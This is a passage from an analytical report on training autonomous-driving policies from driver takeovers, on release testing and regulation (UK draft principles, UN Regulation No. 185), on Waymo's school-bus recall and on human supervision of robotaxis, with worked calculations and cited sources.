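The new method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed policy and 37 more than direct imitation. Direct imitation did worse than the deployed policy in two categories, but only by five cut-in scenes and one obstacle scene, which is weak evidence that copying takeovers does harm. The 37-scene gap is better evidence that copying misses much of what could be learned from them.

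The longest shifts seem to have mattered most. The policy succeeded in 75.93 per cent of scenes with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and in 81.48 per cent with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Many drivers may have acted much later than the best moment. But Ren and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so some of the difference could be noise.

They also report no road test of the updated policy. In the simulated scenes, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so an oncoming driver cannot slow down to let it through. The success checks they list cover only collisions and valid output, so a car could pass after stopping needlessly or taking the wrong exit, even though navigation was the largest cause of takeovers. Because every scene came from a takeover, the results cannot show whether ordinary driving got worse.

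Another weakness is that the method leaves the driver's path after the takeover unchanged. If a driver stops the car unnecessarily, the policy may get a better target for the seconds before the takeover but still learn from the unnecessary stop.

### Sorting takeovers by reason

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the reason for a takeover before training on it. They use 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They assume that a policy tends to fail when another road user does something the policy has rarely encountered.

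For each nearby road user, a model trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the road user's real position had a probability below 0.01 per cent, the software treats that moment as the start of the reason for the takeover. For example, if a pedestrian who seemed about to give way speeds up instead, the reason starts when the pedestrian speeds up and ends when the driver takes over. If nobody does anything surprising, the software classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

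The policy then trains in CARLA, where some road users react to the car instead of always replaying recorded movements. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle overtaking and suddenly cutting in. They trained the policy on fewer than 5 per cent of these cases. A case counts as passed if the car neither collides nor gets stuck. Where the researchers did not report a stuck rate, the table gives the percentage left after subtracting passes and collisions.

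| Training method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recordings | 55% | 45% | 0% | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Start the reason at a random moment | 49% | 12% | 39% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Start the reason at the identified moment | 82% | 0% | 18% | 81% | 6% | 13% |

Finding the right moment to start the practice scene clearly helped. When Zhou and colleagues started it at the takeover itself, the policy barely improved, because the mistake had usually come earlier. They say their method prevents excessive caution, and it did leave fewer cars stuck than starting at a random moment. But part of the safety gain came with a new problem, since some cars still got stuck and none did with simple replay.

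The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. The filter correctly classed 92.5 per cent of 2,400 "casual" examples, but these were frames of normal driving, not real takeovers that someone had judged unnecessary. A filter that classed every example as casual would have scored 100 per cent on this test, and Zhou and colleagues give no figure for how many genuine failures theirs catches.

In their bus study, Yang and colleagues check more directly whether a takeover was needed. To estimate what would have happened without the driver, they replayed the takeovers in simulation with the original planner in control, and kept 756 cases in which it consistently failed. In one case, the bus had detected a red light but still planned to drive through it. Zhou and colleagues' filter could discard such a case as casual, because no other road user did anything unusual.

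Yang and colleagues then created safe and unsafe variations of each case and trained the planner to tell them apart. On more than 2,500 simulated scenes from past takeovers, the planner's overall score rose from 44.56 to 69.66, while direct imitation reached 51.53. Their headline gain of 48.6 per cent matches neither comparison. The progress score rose from 41.08 to 75.42, so the bus did not score better simply by standing still. Comfort fell slightly, from 61.28 to 58.70.

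### Learning with a human ready to intervene

Li and colleagues trained a real vehicle as it drove on campus roads at Tianjin University, starting with an untrained policy. A human could take over at any time. The developers wrote no reward for good driving. Whenever the human intervened, the system gave the human's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1.

Training then spreads these values to the moments before the takeover. If each step passes back 99 per cent of the value that follows it, and there are ten steps a second, a value of −1 becomes about −0.90 one second earlier, ignoring the other terms in the calculation. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the actions that lead to a bad situation as well as the final one, which partly compensates for late takeovers.

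The vehicle drove almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps, and the human took over often. Takeovers then became less frequent, but increased again around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle had to deal with more pedestrians, cyclists and cars. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the training route without help. The run lasted 100,000 steps, which Li and colleagues describe as about two hours, although at ten steps a second it would take nearly 2.8 hours.

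The vehicle also drove on a second route where it had not trained. Ren's and Zhou's groups do not provide such real-world evidence for their updated policies. But the evidence covers only two campus routes, and Li and colleagues give no success rate for either. Their method also treats every takeover as correct, which is more reasonable for one attentive supervisor than for thousands of customers.

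Huang and colleagues drop that assumption. When a human takes over in their simulator, the system compares the human's action with one from standard traffic formulas, which the researchers call physics-based. One formula sets the car's acceleration:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\eta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front and $s^*$ the gap it should have. The maximum acceleration is $a$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a desired speed of 20, and has a gap of 20 metres when it should have 24.5. With $\eta = 4$ and $a = 1.5$, the car should slow down by about 1.2 metres per second every second. A second formula handles lane changes and accounts for how much they would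 make other vehicles brake.

The system estimates the long-term value of the human's action and the formula's action, and generally carries out the one with the higher estimate. The formula's action is therefore a fallback only during a takeover, when the human's guidance might be poor. The system learns to estimate these values from earlier demonstrations by a human or an expert policy.

Huang and colleagues compared experienced mentors, who had at least 20 hours' practice in the simulator, with amateurs, who had less than one hour. With the fallback, policies trained by experienced mentors succeeded in 85 per cent of test drives, and those trained by amateurs in 83 per cent. With an earlier method that had no fallback, the figures were 82 and 75 per cent. The fallback also cut safety violations during training with amateurs from about 166 to 35.

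The system chose the human's action in about 60 to 70 per cent of experienced mentors' interventions throughout training. For amateurs, the share fell almost to zero by about step 25,000 of 30,000. Huang and colleagues suggest fatigue or inconsistency as the cause, but they tested neither. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) had concluded that human guides need only common sense, even if their actions are undesirable. The amateurs' results without the fallback suggest this was optimistic.

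Huang and colleagues claim that the learned policy will do at least as well as the traffic formulas. This guarantee is modest, because the formulas alone succeeded in only 31 per cent of drives and often got stuck behind traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. It also depends on accurate estimates of each action's value, and nobody tested the system on a road. On a road, falling back on the formulas could make a car ignore a driver who has just taken the wheel. A driver-assistance system would be safer if it always obeyed the driver and used the formulas only to decide which records to train on.

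### Guidelines for using takeover records

Developers should record the reason for each takeover. A safety operator can say it aloud once the road is clear, but a customer should answer after the trip, since a question in traffic would be distracting. A short list of reasons would be enough: danger, traffic law, navigation, discomfort, personal choice or unsure. In a related method, described in *Learning from Mistakes* (Ren et al., 2026), models that combine images, language and driving also receive language-based training about the moments before a takeover.

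Discomfort should be treated separately from danger, because a driver can feel uneasy about a pass that was safe for everyone. Replaying the scene without the takeover, as in the bus study, is a useful first check. If the car would have hit someone or broken the law, the record belongs with the safety cases. If the pass would have been safe, the takeover can still show which of two acceptable paths people prefer. A human reviewer should look at unclear cases, because wrongly discarding one may leave a dangerous fault in place.

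Developers should record when the problem began as well as when the driver acted. A single correction for the delay between the two will not suit everyone. Zhou and colleagues found that individually identified starting moments worked better than any of four fixed ones, and Ren and colleagues let the scorer choose among several shifts.

Developers must keep some takeovers out of training to use for testing. They should separate whole events rather than individual frames. Ren and colleagues' training data contains about 359 frames per takeover, many of them nearly identical, so a random split would put almost the same images in both the training and test sets. Zhou and colleagues tested on all their cases, including the few they had trained on. The bus study does not report whether its test scenes exclude the 756 training cases. Since bus takeovers cluster at particular turns and merges, holding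 out entire locations would also help. The test set should also include ordinary drives without takeovers. Passing the test is only one part of the decision to release an update.

Collisions can fall because a vehicle has become too cautious, so developers should also count needless stops, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Close agreement with the human driver is a poor substitute for these measures, because the human may be too cautious as well. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes field tests over nine rounds of driving and retraining. When another vehicle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The trained vehicle gradually learned to go round behind the other vehicle, an improvement that a test measuring only similarity to the expert would have counted as an error.

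### Customers as unpaid teachers

Customers who correct a driver-assistance system are unpaid and usually untrained, unlike safety operators. Ren and colleagues do not report separate results for customers and safety testers, so it is unclear whether one group's takeovers improved the policy more. They also do not say whether the drivers knew about or agreed to this use of their records.

Developers have a reasonable case for learning from customers' takeovers. Customers have to supervise the car anyway, the vehicle records each takeover automatically, and a correction at one junction may prevent a crash there later. Discarding that information would leave other drivers to face the same fault.

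The arrangement is still uneven, because the developer benefits from risks that other people bear. A takeover is often valuable to the developer because the car has just endangered its driver, passengers or nearby cyclists. That danger matters more than the lack of payment, and paying for each takeover would make things worse by rewarding drivers for intervening needlessly or letting trouble develop. Developers should instead use trained operators to find as many faults as they can before customers encounter them, and should never ask customers to delay a takeover to get a more informative recording.

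When a developer asks separately for permission to train on takeovers, it should tell owners that the vehicle saves video from before and after each takeover, and that the developer may use that video to change how other cars drive. The phrase "product improvement" is too vague to convey this. The developer should also explain that if an owner later withdraws permission, it can delete the recording from its dataset, but would generally need to retrain any policy that has already learned from the recording to remove its influence.

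An owner's permission does not cover everyone else in the recording. Other people may drive the car, and pedestrians have no practical way to refuse. Using only recordings from owners who consent can also skew the training data. If most of those owners are confident motorway drivers, the policy will learn mainly from their idea of when to intervene. Developers could correct for this by adding recordings from paid operators on other kinds of roads, rather than pressing reluctant customers to take part.

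## Testing before release and after each update

A retrained policy can do well on held-out takeovers and still be unfit for the road, so someone has to decide whether to release it. Under American federal rules, the developer decides. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. Britain and the countries that apply a new UN regulation plan to have a public authority examine the vehicle first.

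### Waymo's release procedure

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the fullest company account of a release procedure. It describes three systems that Waymo adapts from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The driver plans the car's path. The simulator generates traffic that responds to the driver's actions, so its tests are closed-loop. The critic searches for poor driving and evaluates it.

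Waymo's large models are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce what the large ones do, a process called distillation. A release test has to use the small model that will drive the car, because distillation could lose a behaviour that is rarely needed.

Training runs in two loops. In the first, the driver practises in the simulator through reinforcement learning. The second loop starts on the road:

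1. The critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driver on them.
3. The new version drives in the simulator, and the critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version only if its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

The second step resembles how Ren and colleagues replaced the paths that led to takeovers, except that a model, rather than a person taking the wheel, identifies the bad moments.

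Once the car is on the road, a separate layer of software checks each path the driver model proposes against an explicit list of objects and lanes, which the foundation model produces alongside its internal calculations. This layer can enforce limits that training only encourages. It will probably not help if the car fails to detect a cyclist, because the cyclist would be missing from the list.

This account is Waymo's own, and it includes no pass marks, number of test scenes or example of a version that failed. It also doesn't specify how far human ratings train the critic, which could learn from raters, fixed formulas or both. Waymo has published human ratings of driving in its WOD-E2E dataset, but that does not show that the critic uses them. Waymo says it once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings.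 As human demonstrations become a smaller part of the data, the critic's standards matter more, and so does who set them.

Waymo presents it as a strength that the three systems come from the same foundation model, because an improvement to that model helps them all. But the systems could also share the model's mistakes. If the foundation model misread a particular warning light, the driver might ignore the light, the simulator might show other cars ignoring it too, and the critic might not flag the error. A safety reviewer would want some test scenes and judgements from outside this family of models.

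### Britain's draft safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British transport secretary to consider a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft statement of ten principles, on which the government consulted from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The principles do not mention raters or takeovers. The table's right-hand column gives an inferred example of how training on human feedback could work against each principle.

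| Draft principle | How feedback training could work against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Recorded drivers often exceed the speed limit |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | The policy copies abrupt, late takeovers |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Raters reward a risky pass because nothing happened |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Most of the recordings come from dry days |
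| 5. Behave predictably | The policy switches between the styles of different drivers |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Passengers supply more feedback than pedestrians |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | Raters who never cycle approve of close passes |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Few recordings include an ambulance |
| 9. Drive autonomously only within design limits | The car strays outside them, nobody takes over, and the log counts as good driving |
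| 10. Take account of the territory | Takeovers come from a country with different road habits |

Principle 6 is less strict than the European recommendation that no category of road user may be worse off. Under this principle, vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which seems to allow a small increase. In its own commentary, the department is stricter, saying that better overall safety should not make any group less safe.

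The vehicles must be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Act would also allow a standard above careful and competent. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted one, and research by DG Cities found that it could significantly increase public support. The department chose the careful and competent standard because nobody had defined the higher one, and because exceeding the international rules could delay vehicles that might save lives. It also found that people had suggested many of the same behaviours for both standards.

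The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It argued that British trials would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise.

A short calculation supports the point about small trials. If a vehicle has $\lambda$ serious crashes per mile, the chance that it has none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

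$$m \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

If careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles, self-driving vehicles would need to drive about 30 million miles in total without one to provide good evidence that they are safer. Fifty trial cars that each drove 40,000 miles a year would take 15 years to cover that distance, and judging one software version by itself would mean starting again after every update.

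The draft therefore relies on behaviour that an assessor can test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs British driving tests, has worked with Britain's vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition of a careful and competent driver as one good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

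Driving tests made for people are less reliable for neural networks. An examiner who watches a learner handle two roundabouts can reasonably assume that the learner understands roundabouts, but a trained policy may handle both and fail at a third that looks slightly different in its camera images. Assessors would need to test many variations of each scene, mostly in simulation, before they could infer much about how the policy would drive elsewhere.

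The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported a standard of "careful and competent" driving, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. They found the phrase ambiguous and tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash statistics. One person suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. The department cites these answers in favour of behavioural principles. The answers show that the public would find such principles natural, but not that a vehicle which passes a behavioural test will crash less.

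The ten principles omit several subjects. The department treated the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit, and left cyber security, explainability, software updates, passenger safety, cooperation with investigations and learning from incidents to other parts of the regulatory system. For example, authorisation conditions could require the company responsible for the vehicle to keep its software up to date. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation, so the draft does not specify how much testing a retrained policy would need. Explainability is the most serious omission, because a vehicle could satisfy all ten principles without anyone being able to explain why it drives as it does.

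Only Principle 10 refers to data from human drivers. When this data is used to show that a vehicle is safe, it should represent comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This standard covers safety evidence but does not clearly cover the recordings used to train the policy. A developer could train on impatient drivers and then use data from careful ones to show that the vehicle is safe. Extending the standard to demonstrations and takeovers would be sensible, and it would exclude much ordinary driving.

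### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The forum voted on the same rules twice because two treaties govern vehicle standards and different countries belong to each, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first vote and backed the rules unanimously. Under that treaty, a vehicle approved in one country needs no further checks in the others. GlobalAutoRegs now lists the text as UN Regulation No. 185. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the rules to a 1998 treaty. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes texts under the 1998 treaty as non-binding templates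 that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

Reports give different dates for when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, but a UN working party official told AFP he expected January 2027. The British consultation also gives early 2027, so the later date is more likely.

The rules start at Level 3, where a driver may have to resume control, although news reports called them a framework for "fully autonomous" vehicles. They do not cover the Level 2 systems that customers supervise, which supply many of the driver takeovers used in training.

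A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures covering a vehicle from design to retirement. It must also submit a safety case, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and fit a recorder for safety data. After release, it must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. As a general principle, the vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

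In a safety case, a manufacturer might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at crossings. It would argue that the car detects them, predicts that they will cross and brakes in time, and would support this with evidence from track tests, simulated crossings and road records. It would also have to show that the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

According to session reports reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is an advantage for trained policies, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed test without making it safer in general. But the result depends heavily on how well the assessor can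 challenge the manufacturer's argument. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply the "competent and careful" comparison, and no single approach would be presumed best. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with different ideas of a careful driver.

Neither Inside Global Tech nor WAM lists a specific check on training data or human feedback among the regulation's main requirements. The audit of the safety management system is broad enough that an auditor might well ask how a company selects takeovers or instructs raters, but this is an inference.

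Governments were discussing the gap in October 2026. The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development and changes to the model, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce what it did or find the cause of an accident. Japan suggested first deciding whether these systems need their own requirements. The forum's working group expects to finish its final draft amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so binding rules on training data could be years away.

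There is also disagreement over whether each update needs a new assessment. According to one paper before the forum, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, regulated safety systems do not learn little by little on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have assessed again before sending it to vehicles. This fits the German commission's distinction between learning and self-learning systems. The Dutch proposal would regulate the organisation that makes the updates instead of approving each model update again. That would suit a company that retrains often, but a well-run organisation can still release a bad version.

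### An update that introduced a fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road.

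Both parts had a sensible purpose, but together they caused the fault. A test with only a stopped bus could have missed the fault, because it occurred only when the software also classified the car as blocking someone. After an update, developers therefore need to repeat old tests on functions they did not mean to change, and vary the surrounding traffic. The recall report does not identify which tests the August release passed. It also does not link the fault to human feedback, so the case is evidence about updates in general, not about ratings or takeovers.

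Waymo released the software widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every car received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company decided to conduct a formal recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, and it filed the report on 10 December.

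Waymo was quick compared with recalls that require garage visits, but 44 days still passed between the first known case and the first corrected car. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road.

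The fault in the recall report may not explain every incident. Atlanta's schools counted six incidents beginning in May 2025, three months before the August release. In at least one Austin case, a remote assistant also gave a wrong answer, which a change to the driving software alone would not prevent.

A company can also keep a vehicle away from situations it handles badly while engineers look for a remedy. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). It did use such restrictions in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars slowing but not stopping for some flooded lanes on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated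 its maps. In June it again changed the scope of its operations after recalling 3,871 systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA (2026). Pausing the service in Austin for a few hours on school days would have cost the company money and inconvenienced passengers, but it would have protected children while the correction was still unproven.

### Incidents after the fix

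In December 2025, Waymo said its November software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. By late January 2026, CBS News had counted at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own inquiry.

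NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 systems in the original recall report. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

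Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has opened a query but has not yet concluded whether the remedy failed.

Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was much longer, so the weekly rate may still have fallen. Suppose the cars illegally passed 18 buses in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025 and 30 in the following 50 weeks. The rate would have fallen from 2 a week to 0.6. Adjusting for growth in the fleet's mileage would make the improvement larger, while adjusting for school holidays would make it smaller. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

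Waymo's reply has a similar gap, because violations during a period without citations may have gone unnoticed or unreported. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Even so, the incidents after November show that the correction, which Waymo had validated before release, did not end the behaviour at once. After correcting a fault, developers should keep measuring it for months and compare how often it occurs per relevant encounter.

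### Crash rates

The school-bus violations should be considered together with Waymo's crash record, which looks far better than that of human drivers. Some of the evidence for that record depends more on the company than the rest does.

| Kind of evidence | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement, December 2025 | Waymo, quoted by NPR | 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians |
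| Peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million driverless miles, to January 2025 | Waymo, cited by the Department for Transport | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| Insurance research on 25.3 million miles, with a peer-reviewed method | Researchers using data from Waymo, cited by the Department for Transport | 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |
| Outside analyses | Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI*, cited by NPR | Support for the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers |

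Other specialists checked the methods in peer review, but Waymo did the research on its own fleet. The insurance figures depend less on Waymo's judgment, because an injured person or the owner of a damaged car has a reason to make a claim whatever the company thinks of the crash. However, the researchers still relied on data that Waymo provided. Together, the figures make it likely that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than typical human drivers in the places where they operate.

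These results do not establish that the cars drive as well as careful and competent people, since the comparison is mostly with drivers in general. The Department for Transport notes that one operator also compares its system with an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, which is closer to the British standard. It adds that the findings concern one company and may not apply to others or to British roads. The results also cannot show what human feedback contributed, because they measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of routes.

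A bad update also takes a long time to show up in crash rates. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, or some 14 million miles between the wide release in mid-September and the start of the correction. If human drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet with the same crash rate would have about a one-in-four chance of driving 14 million miles without one. The published figures combine many software versions, so the average could look good even if one version were worse.

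The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the crash totals, even though a child was in the road in one case. Waymo's chief safety officer argued that the cars were still better than people around school buses and cited more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. But human drivers there vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

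Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give earlier warning of problems. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of simple warning measures to the UN group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, using an American collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The test scored how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could help a developer judge a new version within weeks, but a car that passes a stopped school bus while the road is clear may score well on both. Developers and regulators therefore need to count traffic violations separately, including those that hurt nobody.

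## Supervising the vehicle on the road

Testing cannot find every fault before release, so companies also rely on people to step in while a vehicle is in traffic. The person may be in the driver's seat or in an office hundreds of miles away, and their location largely determines what they can see and how quickly they can act.

### Four supervision arrangements

| Supervisor | What they see | What they can do | How long they have |
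|---|---|---|---|
| Customer using driver assistance | The road, the mirrors and the dashboard | Steer or brake at any time | Often a second or two, without warning |
| Safety operator | The same view, with training in what to watch for | Steer or brake at any time, then report the fault | Often a second or two, without warning |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and other data from the car | Answer a question, suggest a path or tell the car to stop | Seconds or minutes, if the car can wait safely |
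| Remote driver | Live video that arrives slightly late | Steer, brake and accelerate | As long as a driver in the seat, minus the network delay |

Customers and safety operators have the same controls, but customers need only an ordinary licence, while California expects more of operators. Its 2018 rules require operators to have training, three years of driving experience, no more than one point on their licence and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its latest rules adds that operators must watch the traffic, how the car steers and brakes, and how the automated system responds to its surroundings.

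Remote assistants can help only when the car has time to wait for them, so they can do little about a collision that is one second away. They can still be useful afterwards. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Remote drivers can control the car directly, but they see the road late and their commands take time to arrive. Suppose the video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver and the braking command takes 100 milliseconds to reach the car. Together, these delays add about 5.4 metres to the distance the car travels before it starts to brake at 30 mph, and about 1.8 metres at 10 mph.

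### Attention when the car drives well

Customers and safety operators have to watch the road continuously, which people do badly when they seldom have to intervene. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated engine system in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks by hand. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. A driver who has come to trust a steady system and has a phone within reach is closer to the volunteers who caught only 33 per cent.

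Something similar happens in ordinary cars. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts. Half drove a Volvo that could steer within its lane and control its speed. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. Ten drivers is a small group, but the change appeared in the same people as they got used to the car.

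Paid operators can lose focus too. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before impact. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little about operator complacency.

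An automated car can become safer overall even as the driver supervising it becomes less attentive. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver catches 99 per cent of them. Over a million miles, the driver misses 100 mistakes. A later version makes one every 10,000 miles, but the driver now catches only 70 per cent, and so misses 30 over the same distance. A developer who assumed the driver was as alert as before would have expected only one missed mistake.

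The same loss of attention makes periods without a takeover less reliable as training data, especially when the car has recently driven well. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would let developers exclude periods when the driver looked away. More importantly, it could also warn the driver at the time.

Warnings work only if they come early enough. A driver on a motorway at 110 km/h who spends five seconds on a text message travels about 150 metres in that time.

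### Waymo's remote assistants

Remote assistance avoids this problem. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not monitor cars continuously. Instead, the car sends a request when its software needs information, an assistant replies, and the software can use or reject the reply.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. The 70 included a team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. All assistants need a driving licence, and Waymo checks their driving history, criminal record, colour vision and spatial recognition, and tests them for drugs.

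Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's response agents work in the Philippines. He said that the agents guide the vehicles but do not drive them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*.

Advising a car differs from controlling it, because an assistant who never operates the brakes cannot cause a crash by braking too late. But if the car waits for the assistant's answer before moving, that answer can determine whether it moves.

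A remote assistant also joins after a situation has begun and has to work out what is happening from whatever images the car sends, perhaps moments after dealing with another car in another city. A person in the driver's seat would have seen the last minute of the trip and could hear a siren or turn to look at a pedestrian.

### The Markey inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office set out their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which it describes as the first detailed examination of the subject.

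None of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. A high number could mean that the cars cannot operate without people, or that developers have set them to request help even when uncertainty is slight, which may be safer than having them proceed without it. To distinguish between these explanations, regulators would need to know which situations trigger requests, how often assistants give wrong answers and what happens when nobody answers. The total would still be worth publishing on its own because it would show how much work each assistant has.

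The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The table shows one-way delays in milliseconds. A dash means the published findings include no figure.

| Company | Average or typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
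| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | – |
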